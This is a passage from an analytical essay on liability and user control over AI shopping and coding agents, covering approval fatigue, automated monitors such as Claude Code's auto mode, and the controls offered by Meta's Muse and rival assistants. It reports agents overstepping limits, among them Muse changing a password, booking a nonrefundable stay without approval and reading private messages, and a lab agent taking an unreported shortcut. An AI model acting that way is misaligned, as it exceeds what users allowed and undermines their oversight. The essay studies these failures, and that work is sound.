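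Anderson found that most of the fraud did not involve breaking the machines' encryption. Thieves intercepted cards in the post, bank staff abused their access, and badly designed systems left openings that nobody had looked for. Customers could do nothing about this. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) he reported that American banks suffered much less fraud than British banks although they spent less on security, because they spent it more effectively. British bank staff could dismiss complaints, so they had little reason to find out what had gone wrong. The American rule did invite some false claims, which cost the average bank about $15,000 a year according to an estimate in the 1993 paper.

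This comparison covers only a few countries, which differed in more than their refund rules, but it is plausible that losses lead to better security when they fall on whoever can find and fix the fault. The American rules for agents look more like the old British rules for cash machines. Wells Fargo's go furthest. According to Realtid's Swedish report *Bankerna*, its customers must withdraw an agent's access in time, keep proof that they did so and show it on request. A customer who has told an agent to stop may have no way to show why it carried on.

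Copying the American cash-machine rule exactly would not solve the problem, because a bank owned or chose its cash machines but cannot repair another company's agent. A bank that had to refund every agent's mistake would have a strong reason to keep agents out, as several already do, partly because they also fear losing cheap deposits. The developer is in the position of the 1980s American bank, since it writes the prompts, sets the defaults and holds the logs. But users have more influence over an agent than over a cash machine because they write its instructions, so the developer's liability should probably stop where the user's instruction clearly allowed the purchase.

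### The costs and limits of developer liability

Making developers pay has several supporters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the "best way to guarantee safety" is to hold AI's creators liable for what they build. A New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Nirav Kamdar, an Amazon Pay executive, came close to the same position. He thought the customer could be responsible for a vague mandate and the regulated company behind the agent for breaking a clear one, Lukka (2026) reports in *BFSI Summit*.

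Developers stress that liability could make agents less autonomous. At a 4% commission, a developer that had to refund the full price of every wrong order would lose money once more than 4% of orders went wrong. If 5% did, it would lose an average of $1.50 on each $150 order, even if the order saved the shopper $10 worth of effort. It might then ask for approval every time or deal only with a few large shops. A $2 fee would keep the service going and leave both the developer and the shopper better off, so this problem is greatest for agents that are free to use. Courts could also set damages too high. At 50 cents per missed review instead of 20, even a developer that captured the user's whole gain would ask the user to review all 100 purchases.

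There is already some evidence of such caution. TechRadar reports that Google and Anthropic have introduced tools that let their AI read financial data but not move money. The Mondaq alert notes that making users consent to each merchant's terms would reduce disputes but make the product less attractive. Kamdar expects clear rules to have the opposite effect, and compares liability to the brakes that give a driver the confidence to go fast. Both effects are likely, since well-defined liability would reassure hesitant users and unpredictable liability would mostly discourage developers.

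A speaker at an event covered by Keith (2026), in *Panel*, explained that a negligence claim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The cause is hard to trace because several companies may have modified an open-source model before it reached the user. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* imagines a shopper who asks for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. That instruction is too vague to show whether the agent disobeyed it.

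At present a merchant has to prove authorisation to keep its money, although the developer usually has the best evidence. The American cash-machine rule is a partial model for fixing this, because it made the bank, which held the records, prove its case. A similar presumption against developers would encourage them to keep good logs by making missing ones expensive. No presumption would help with harm that has no identifiable victim, such as higher prices caused by many agents favouring the same marketplace.

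Liability also does little to deter a company that cannot pay. If a faulty update from a developer with $1 million in assets causes $50 million in losses, the developer can lose only 2% of that amount. In the worked example, it would therefore respond to only 0.4 cents of the 20-cent harm and offer 75.2 reviews instead of 85. The panel that Keith describes discussed compulsory insurance along the lines of the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. An insurer could restore some of the incentive by charging more for an agent with weak controls, but it would first need data on how often agents go wrong.

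Certification doesn't depend on the developer being able to pay damages, since an agent that fails the standard loses its access before it does any harm. But the certifier has to know in advance which safeguards matter, whereas liability leaves the developer to work that out. A developer also has to pay for the tests however few users it has. With a thousand users, a $100,000 audit would cost $100 per user, more than the $72.25 that the best level of review is worth in the example.

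## The case that more controls can leave users worse off

Liability and certification both push developers to add controls, but controls help only if people use them well. On the fourth view of the supply question, people often won't. Every prompt takes attention, people who see too many prompts stop reading them, and a user who has tapped "approve" is easier to blame when a purchase goes wrong.

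Chan and colleagues concede much of this. They expect people to ignore frequent warnings, and they cite research in which people trusted automated systems without checking them. They think AI monitors could eventually catch problems better than humans do, but a developer may weaken the monitor to save money.

### How a prompt can move the blame

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, argue that companies rely on users to keep agents safe without equipping them to do so. Users need to know what the agent can do, observe what it is doing, control its behaviour and intervene in time. Developers concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Such users risk becoming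 "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others caused.

The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then the group's, but it used one fly to represent them all. By luck, the answer still fell within the permitted margin, and the team found the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps. Shoppers mostly lack scientists' professional reasons for checking, so the problem is probably worse in shopping, though Passi and Singh did not study shopping. They add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than a poor one, because its users grow complacent.

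An approval prompt could shift losses from merchants to shoppers, because a tap on it gives the merchant good proof in a payment dispute that the cardholder authorised the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of an agent's $150 orders are wrong, and that without a prompt the shopper recovers the money in 80% of those cases. The shopper's expected loss is 60 cents per order. If the shopper reads the prompt carelessly, so that it stops only half of the wrong orders, and can no longer dispute the rest, the expected loss rises to $1.50. The shopper comes out ahead only if the prompt stops more than 80% of wrong orders. Much of the shopper's extra loss is a gain to merchants, so society may still be better off.

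### Tired reviewers in the worked example

With full attention, 100 reviews a year save the user $100 and other people $20. They take $50 worth of attention, so the net gain is $70. If so many prompts halve the share of losses that the user catches, the savings fall to $60 and the net gain to $10, which is less than the $23.25 from 15 careful reviews. The $10 all goes to other people, because the user's $50 in savings only covers the attention spent.

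If a is the share of losses caught, compared with a careful reviewer, the net gain from 100 reviews is

120a − 50.

It exceeds $23.25 only when a is above 61%. People who stop reading also save time, which weakens the result slightly. If a reflexive tap takes 10 cents' worth of attention and catches a tenth of the losses, 100 taps are worth $2.

Attention more plausibly fades by degrees. Suppose the share caught falls by half a percentage point with each extra yearly review, so that it is 75% at 50 reviews and 50% at 100. The combined gain from q reviews is then

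(1 − 0.005q)(2.20q − 0.01q²) − 0.50q,

which peaks at about 49 reviews and $39. The 85 reviews that were best for an attentive user would be worth only $23. The 45 reviews that a commission-earning developer offered in the earlier example would be nearly ideal, although that developer would offer fewer once it also allowed for fatigue. An outsider who only counts prompts therefore cannot tell a developer that is protecting its commission from one that is sparing its users.

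*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) also found, in a simulation, that sending more actions for review can let more dangerous ones through. Software scored the risk of 125 actions by coding agents and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was fully reliable up to a set capacity, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further action, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, sending every action let 39% through, while the best rate, 72%, let 22% through. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed decline in reliability.

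### How people answer approval prompts

Approval fatigue is users' tendency to approve actions without checking them when prompts are frequent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have both named it as a core vulnerability. Anthropic has published the most detailed data on it, from its coding agent Claude Code, which used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

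Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. That August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse when asked about the task as a whole. Many also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, often one broad enough to cover almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

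Users' oversight habits change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

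That is plausible, but the data cannot show whether users stepped in soon enough, or what the automatically approved actions did. Only some interruptions were strictly about oversight. About 32% supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself classified these reasons. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The figures describe one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, where many mistakes are easier to undo than a plane ticket purchase.

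To test whether users pay attention to approval prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was announcing a replacement for the prompts. But the fall from 17% to 5% is good evidence of fatigue. Most testers also missed the danger early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, so asking less often would not have helped them.

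People outside the software industry did better in the experiment with the scripted 18-action day. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports that the 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned goals. They read plain descriptions that named the recipient or the amount, and answered 18 prompts instead of hundreds. Even so, about a third of them let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had asked for. The day was simulated, with no real money at stake.

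Participants in that study felt highly in control under all three of the permission designs it compared, including the one that blocked the least. If that holds for real products, a control can win customers without protecting them, and competition could produce many prompts that mostly just reassure users. Developers may also misread users' approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue, so an agent that treats them as a settled preference could misjudge what the user wants.

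### Overruling a biased shopping agent

A prompt protects a shopper only if the shopper sometimes says no. In Affonso's simulation, a platform and its sellers learned to exploit a shopping agent's biases. In a further test, consumers could overrule the agent some of the time.

| Share of recommendations overruled | Consumers' loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37.1% |
| 10% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 29.7% |
| 30% | 24.5% |
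| 40% | 19.9% |
| 50% | 15.1% |

The simulation measures consumer benefit as the quality of the product consumers end up with minus its price, on an artificial scale. The average is 0.303 in a fair market, where the platform ranks by quality and sellers neither tune their descriptions nor bid for position. It falls to 0.191 when the platform and sellers both learn to exploit the agent. The table's first row shows this loss.

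In the model, consumers who overrule the agent always pick the highest-quality product and spend no time doing so. This overstates the benefit of human oversight, because real shoppers would sometimes choose badly and some would approve purchases out of habit. The model also understates the benefit by making overrides random, whereas a sensible shopper would check the largest or strangest purchases first.

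The table's percentages also seem to understate how much consumers gain by overruling half of the agent's recommendations. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, so each override is worth 0.41, more than the average purchase in the fair market. If half the purchases yielded 0.41 and the other half 0.191, consumers would average about 0.30, almost exactly what they had before anyone exploited the agent. A loss of 15.1% makes sense only if the fair market used for comparison has the same share of overrides, which would raise its average to about 0.36. On that reading, the remaining loss comes from the purchases that nobody checked.

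Few people are likely to check that often. Affonso considers a rate of 10% to 20% realistic, which would remove between 9% and 20% of the loss. Repairing the simulated agent so that it judged products only on quality and price removed the entire loss. But a consumer cannot make that repair, and a company that earns money from the ranking has little reason to.

### How much people use and value controls over advertising

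The suspicion that companies hold back advertising controls matters less if few people would use them. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions came from people who had used the US industry's scheme to opt out of ads based on browsing history. Advertisers paid 52% less for those impressions, so each person who opted out cost the industry money. Few people may have opted out because they didn't care, or because the option sat behind a small icon. Most people refused tracking when Apple prompted them to choose, which suggests that the icon was a large part of the reason.

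A low rate of use does not reveal how much people would gain from a control. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring that gain. For years Facebook had withheld all ads from a random 0.5% of its users. The researchers recruited 53,166 people from the groups with and without ads, and used choices with real money at stake to find out how much each would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The median was about $32, with no significant difference between the groups. The study could have detected a difference of about $3.18, so it rules out a typical loss from ads much above a tenth of what Facebook is worth to its users. Either ads bother people little, or useful ads make up for the nuisance. Several of the researchers worked at Meta.

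If the same holds for agents, society would lose little from the lack of a switch that hides advertisements. But the experiment is decent evidence only about a banner beside a chatbot's reply, and weak evidence about a payment that changes the reply. Facebook's advertisements are labelled and sit between other posts, while a paid suggestion can replace the answer the user asked for. People also cannot take into account a cost they never notice, such as the $29 overpaid for the sponsored headphones.

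Controls on screen time also cut a platform's advertising income, and people do use them. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a trial with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Those given an app for setting optional daily limits on their own use spent 22 minutes (16%) less a day on social media and similar apps over 12 weeks. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 people whose phones paused briefly whenever they opened an app they wanted to use less. They turned back 36% of the time, and by the sixth week they were trying to open those apps 37% less often than in the first. The interruption kept working despite frequent repetition, unlike the prompts in Claude Code. The participants had chosen it and wanted to be stopped, which is rarely true of someone waiting for an agent to finish.

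### Replacing most of the prompts

Defenders of user control attribute these findings to badly designed prompts, and a good deal of evidence supports them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which the effect of security warnings depended strongly on their design, and adds that an agent's action may not contain the facts needed to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, such as the name of a script but not what it would do.

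*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that people approve just to keep the agent going when systems display the agent's processing instead of what a supervisor needs. Passi and Singh do not want fewer controls either, but friction at the few points where a user can still change the outcome. Amazon's agent-building service, Bedrock Agents, offers one form of this friction by handing an action back so that a person can change its details, which takes more thought than tapping yes or no.

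A rule set in advance takes attention only once, but it has to decide cases without prompting the user again. In the experiment with the 18-action day, 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back as prompts. As a group they blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for participants who reviewed each action individually. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably reduce total time. "Never" rules stopped every overreaching action they covered, but few people chose them, perhaps because "spending money" included both the airport ride they wanted and the lounge pass they did not. A cap on the amount or a list of merchants would separate such purchases more precisely.

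Agents could ask for approval only before irreversible actions. Anthropic's February study covered 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Prompting for those alone would mean one question for every 125 actions. Shopping agents would ask more often, since many tickets and bookings are nonrefundable, and the developer would have to know each merchant's refund terms. For reversible actions, the report on the 18-action day suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. However, Chan and colleagues warn that if mistakes are easy to reverse, developers have less reason to prevent them and users have less reason to watch, and the burden shifts to whoever handles the reversals.

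Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing permission prompts with automated monitors. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Auto mode first screens what the agent reads for planted instructions. Then a separate AI model uses the user's messages to check each action that could do real damage. This model does not see the agent's own explanations, so they cannot sway its decisions. A quick check flags anything doubtful for a slower one to reconsider. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

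In the study where human testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the monitor stopped 89%. An earlier version blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones among 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, though the two groups may have been doing different work.

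To compare these arrangements in the worked example, suppose a monitor catches half the losses and costs 5 cents per purchase to run. Both figures are invented.

| Arrangement for 100 purchases | Combined yearly gain |
|---|---|
| User reviews all 100 carefully | $70 |
| User reviews all 100 and catches half the losses | $10 |
| User carefully reviews the 15 riskiest | $23.25 |
| Monitor checks all 100 | $55 |
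| User carefully reviews the 15 riskiest, monitor checks the rest | $63.63 |

A fairly poor monitor with 15 well-chosen prompts comes within $9 of the $72.25 that a tireless user would achieve with 85 reviews. A monitor that blocked many good purchases would do worse. Shopping may also be harder to monitor than code, because a command that deletes a database is dangerous for anyone, while whether a $400 jacket is a mistake depends on the buyer.

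Competition can evidently supply monitors of this kind. Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the extra computing that auto mode uses, and says that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. The monitor makes the product more useful without reducing Anthropic's sales. It can still leave users with less control, because the opaque AI reviewers that Michael and Roesner described are often the only alternative to constant prompts. A developer that earns commissions would also have no reason to build a monitor that flags the $149 sponsored headphones. If the monitor had replaced the approval prompt, the shopper would not see which pair the agent had chosen until it arrived.

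## What agents on sale in 2026 let users control

If competition for trust is enough to make developers supply adequate oversight, most agents should offer controls over both payments and paid suggestions. If developers hold back whatever costs them revenue, approval prompts for purchases should be common, since they reassure new users at a modest cost in commissions, and controls over paid suggestions should be rare. Meta is a demanding test because it depends on advertising, a business worth $243 billion according to Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing*. In September 2026 it released Muse, an agent that shops for people and is free for most uses.

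### How Muse asks before it spends

Meta's agent Muse went on sale in the United States on 8 September and in Britain on 24 November. Each user's agent runs on its own isolated virtual machine in Meta's data centres, so it can keep working after the user closes the app. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent will check with the user before it buys something or sends an email.

A separate program called Sentinel enforces this. When Muse tries to send anything to the internet, Sentinel checks whether an existing permission covers the action and prompts the user if none does, according to SiliconANGLE. Sentinel can also block the action outright, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). In Chan and colleagues' terms, Sentinel is the monitor and the approval card in the chat is the interface. If a user has let Muse browse shops, it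 can compare headphones without further approval, but it needs the user's approval to order a pair.

Users of Meta's Muse can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. They can let Muse read their email without letting it send any, and they can disconnect a service at any time. Tapping the agent's avatar opens an activity log and a list of granted permissions, according to PPC Land. Muse's designers had it stop for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, because they thought a prompt at every step would train people to approve everything. That choice matches the evidence on approval fatigue and suggests that Meta did not add prompts just for show.

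Muse can pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. In the chat, the user approves the total of every purchase, according to Stripe. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, found that it can check out through a merchant's ordinary web form, Shopify or Link. All three methods show the user "Allow" and "Deny" options, PPC Land reports.

According to the help page for the Link wallet, an agent puts the item in a basket and sends a spend request with a maximum amount. The user approves the request with a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey, and Link then gives the agent a card number that works once. A password is not enough, because Link requires proof that a human is approving. If the user ignores the request, it expires and nothing is charged.

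That approval applies only to the amount, so it covers less than many shoppers will assume. Link tells users they are responsible for everything the agent buys, even if it accidentally orders a different product from the one it showed them. A shopper who approves up to $150 for one pair of headphones could therefore receive a different pair for $149, and the purchase would still be within the approval.

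Link also limits an agent's daily spending. The limit varies with the user's purchasing behaviour and the agent, and the user cannot raise it. It protects against a runaway agent but does little for someone on a budget. If the limit were $500, an agent could still spend $15,000 in a 30-day month.

Undo is the weakest of Muse's payment controls, though Meta has done more here than the law requires. Link's purchase protections cover lost and damaged goods, price drops and no-fee returns on eligible purchases. PPC Land found a help page that capped no-fee returns at £250 per claim, but Muse was available only in the United States at the time, and the American caps may differ. When an agent picks the wrong product, Link advises the user to contact the company behind the agent. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does, according to *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse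 AI agent*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A no-fee return would resolve many wrong purchases, but it wouldn't help a user whose agent booked a nonrefundable flight.

### What Meta gave up and what it kept

More surprisingly, Meta's Muse shows no advertisements, and Meta says that it does not share conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with its advertising systems. A year earlier, Meta let conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, influence the advertisements people saw, and people could avoid this only by not using the chatbot, Fortune (2025) reported. Even in August 2026, Meta's privacy policy let it target advertisements using data shared with a new Mac app, including data from business Google accounts, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026).

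This is good evidence for the optimistic view. Shopping requests show advertisers what someone is about to buy, and Meta gave up using them in the product where they would be worth most. The most likely reason is that users have to give an agent much more personal data than a chatbot. Muse is useful only after people connect their email, calendar and payment details, and few would do that if they expected Meta to mine the contents.

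Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, points out that until Meta releases a confidential version, its advertising promise is a policy that the system itself does not enforce. That version would encrypt the virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. Until then, according to AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*, only company rules keep Meta's staff away from the data. Meta also trains its AI models on people's interactions with Muse unless they switch this off, so the default favours the company.

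Meta expects to make money from Muse through subscriptions of $20 or $100 a month for heavy users and fees that merchants pay on purchases made through it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October that Muse would eventually earn more per user than Facebook and Instagram, which bring in several hundred dollars a year from each American user. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, he also said that shopping was the most common use and that purchases averaged $200. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* instead reports that more than a quarter of users exceed $200 on average.

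Meta has not published its fee on purchases. At the 4% that OpenAI once charged, Meta would need $7,500 of purchases a year, or about 38 purchases of $200, to earn $300 from one user. If approval prompts led that user to cancel one purchase in ten, Meta would lose $30 a year. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year regardless of how much the subscriber buys.

How Meta charges the fee will matter at least as much as its size. Suppose Muse has to choose between a pair of headphones at $149 and an equally good pair at $120. Recommending the $149 pair earns Meta an extra $1.16 if both sellers pay 4%, but an extra $5.96 if only the seller of that pair pays. The second case could easily arise. Muse has partnerships with large retailers, including Walmart, Best Buy and Sephora in the United States and Argos and Currys in Britain, but it can also buy from other shops by filling in their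 web forms. A shop that has no contract with Meta presumably pays it nothing.

Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, has described another possible fee, which Meta would charge when Muse saves someone money (International Business Times Australia's *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*). Muse negotiated one cable bill down by $85 a month, or $1,020 a year. If Meta took a hypothetical 10% of the yearly saving, it would earn $102, the same as a 4% commission on $2,550 of shopping. Unlike a commission, which earns Meta more when someone buys more expensive headphones, a savings fee would reward it for finding cheaper ones.

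Neither *Introducing Muse* nor Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) mentions telling users at the moment of purchase whether the merchant is paying a fee, or a setting that makes Muse ignore such fees when it chooses between shops. An advertising filter would have nothing to remove while Muse carries no advertisements, so its absence proves little. The missing fee disclosure is stronger evidence, because Meta had already announced its plan to charge merchants.

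### Complaints from inside Meta

Some of Muse's controls worked less well than Meta described. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the meeting, that Zuckerberg decided in August to release Muse despite safety concerns. In one test, Muse had changed a user's password without permission. The article also reports that Zuckerberg feared losing ground to Instinct, a 14-person startup whose agent was quickly becoming popular. Meta disputes that and says it had delayed Muse for several months to get it right.

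If the account is accurate, competition led Meta to build Sentinel and keep advertisers out because it needed trust, but also to launch before fixing known problems because it feared a rival. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has himself made the optimists' case, arguing that people will reject AI that does not do what they intend. But users learn whether an agent obeys them only after trying it, whereas a rival's lead in the app store is visible at once.

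In November, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done without being asked. One employee said it had booked a nonrefundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another, who had never discussed banking with Muse, received two bank balances in a message about fishing weather. Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to other users or Muse had made them up. Meta called the examples isolated incidents that it had already dealt with, and said the AI model had made up many of them.

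Two dozen posts are weak evidence of how often Muse goes wrong among more than 10 million users, particularly since many came from a group that Meta set up to collect problems. But they do show that an approval prompt can fail, because the Airbnb booking was the kind of action where Muse is supposed to stop for approval.

Muse also reminded an employee to reply to her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she did not remember giving it access to other apps. Reuters and two outside organisations then reproduced the behaviour. On an Android phone, Muse read the message through its permission to see notifications, which one of her colleagues said was on by default. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with tools Apple had built for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Users had technically granted these permissions during setup, but a list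 of granted permissions helps only if users understand what each one allows, and many would not have guessed what these allowed.

Apple closed the route on its laptops that week and introduced new permissions for agents. As with its tracking prompt, Apple restricted an activity from which it earned little. The change also shows that phone and computer makers can limit what an agent reads, even though they cannot see how its developer ranks products.

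Despite these reports, Meta launched Muse in Britain the following week, after agreeing to a voluntary monitoring scheme with the data protection regulator, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*. About a quarter of Muse's users were returning every day in October, a high rate for a new app. That figure predates the Reuters report, so it cannot show whether users punish a developer once they learn of such mistakes.

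### Advertising and checkout in ChatGPT

OpenAI has tried both commissions and advertising, and its Instant Checkout feature shows how a merchant's fee can affect what an assistant recommends. When OpenAI launched the feature in September 2025, it said that the fee would not influence product results. It also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether each had enabled Instant Checkout, along with factors such as price, quality and availability. OpenAI justified this as a convenience for the user, but the merchants that had enabled the feature were also the ones paying OpenAI, and it announced no setting that would let users exclude this factor.

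Instant Checkout had strong payment controls, including confirmation of each order, but OpenAI still retired it after about six months. PYMNTS concludes that signing up merchants does not mean shoppers will buy inside an agent. This counts against the simplest version of the trust argument, that payment controls turn people who browse into buyers. But Instant Checkout also offered few shops, and people who had already found a product could easily buy it on the seller's own site. Muse has similar approval prompts and many users shop with it, so the controls probably neither caused Instant Checkout's failure nor were enough to prevent it.

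OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. Labelled advertisements appear below the answer, and OpenAI says they do not affect the answer and that it does not sell conversations to advertisers. Users could dismiss an advertisement, ask why they were seeing it, delete the data used to choose advertisements and turn off personalisation. They could also avoid advertisements by paying for a higher plan, and people on the free plan could turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

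OpenAI lets users turn off advertisements, which reduces its advertising revenue, but they must either pay or accept fewer free messages. Meta similarly sold Europeans an ad-free subscription to Facebook. The message limit softens OpenAI's conflict of interest, since lower computing costs make up for some of the lost income. People who need many messages and cannot pay keep the advertisements.

The design also excludes the riskiest kind of paid suggestion, the active promotion that swayed readers in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment. But turning off the labelled box would not show users whether a commission had influenced the answer above it.

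Digiday imagines a similar arrangement for Muse, in which the agent recommends one hotel and lists two sponsored alternatives underneath. Advertisers could buy a place beside the recommendation but not the recommendation itself. Digiday also describes advertising that users would never see. The magazine *Time* has made a stripped-down version of its site for agents and sells advertisements in it. Nobody yet knows what agents do with these advertisements. If they work, a developer could keep its own product free of advertisements while other companies' advertisements still shaped the agent's choices.

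### How the main companies compare

The table compares Muse with assistants from the six other large companies. Each row describes the terms as of the dates shown, and companies often revise them.

| Assistant | Consent to a purchase | Paid placement | How a user can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse (November 2026) | User approves each total | No advertisements, but merchant fees planned | No setting announced for merchant fees |
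| OpenAI's ChatGPT (advertising February 2026, wallet November 2026) | User approves each purchase, with spending limits to follow | Labelled advertisements under answers on the cheapest plans | Pay more, or accept fewer free messages |
| Google's checkout in Search (November 2025) | User sets a target price, then confirms before Google buys | Labelled advertisements in Search and its AI Mode | No general switch |
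| Amazon's Rufus (November 2025) | User sets a target price, then Rufus buys without asking again | Sponsored products | No general switch |
| Microsoft's Copilot (January 2026) | User confirms the order at checkout | Labelled advertisements | Personalisation can be off, but the advertisements remain |
| Anthropic's Claude in Chrome (August 2025, advertising policy February 2026) | Claude asks before purchases | None, by public promise | Not needed |
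| Perplexity's Comet (October 2025, advertising policy February 2026) | Comet asks before purchases | Advertising phased out | Not needed |

Nearly all agents ask for the user's consent before buying. The exception is Amazon's automatic purchase, for which a shopper chooses an item and a target price. Rufus orders the item when its price falls to that level, and the shopper has 24 hours to cancel. This design is reasonable for someone who already knows which product they want, because they set the product and price in advance and can cancel the order instead of confirming it.

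Some companies let users reduce how often an agent asks for approval. Anthropic's browser agent has a mode that lets Claude work without asking at each step, though Anthropic said at launch that it would keep some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* describes a choice between approving each purchase and approving a budget for the agent to spend. Stripe's description of Muse mentions only approval of each total, so Muse's users may not have the budget option. The budget option arrived later than the approval prompt, as Spence's model would suggest, because prompts do more to attract hesitant new users.

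Control over paid placement varies much more, roughly according to how each company makes money. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have large advertising businesses, and their shopping assistants show advertisements that users cannot switch off. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers. In February 2026 it promised that Claude would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its answers, and advertised the promise during the Super Bowl. Perplexity had sold sponsored questions since late 2024 but moved away from advertising, which its executives argued would make people doubt the answers.

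Two companies do not fit the prediction that developers withhold controls over paid placement. OpenAI sells advertisements but also sells users a way to avoid them, and Meta, which depends on advertising more than any of the others, has kept it out of Muse. The prediction therefore holds for about half of a very small group. The companies that promise no advertising also show that trust can be worth more than advertising revenue, at least to firms with another source of revenue. But such a promise gives users no control. They cannot turn on sponsored suggestions if they find them useful, and those who dislike them have no protection if the company changes its mind.

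The evidence against the market is strongest on commissions. Anthropic's promise did not rule out Claude handling purchases from start to finish, and Meta and OpenAI have each planned around merchant fees or charged them. Neither company's launch terms for its shopping features let users rank shops without regard to who pays.

Few of these rivals compete directly with Muse as a general-purpose agent. OpenAI released a similar agent, Dots, three weeks after Muse, but only to its high-paying users. Google's Gemini Spark and Apple's new version of Siri lack many of Muse's abilities, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. Muse can shop nearly anywhere except Amazon, which blocks it, and a free user who wants an agent that can do this has little choice of controls.

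### What developers disclose about oversight

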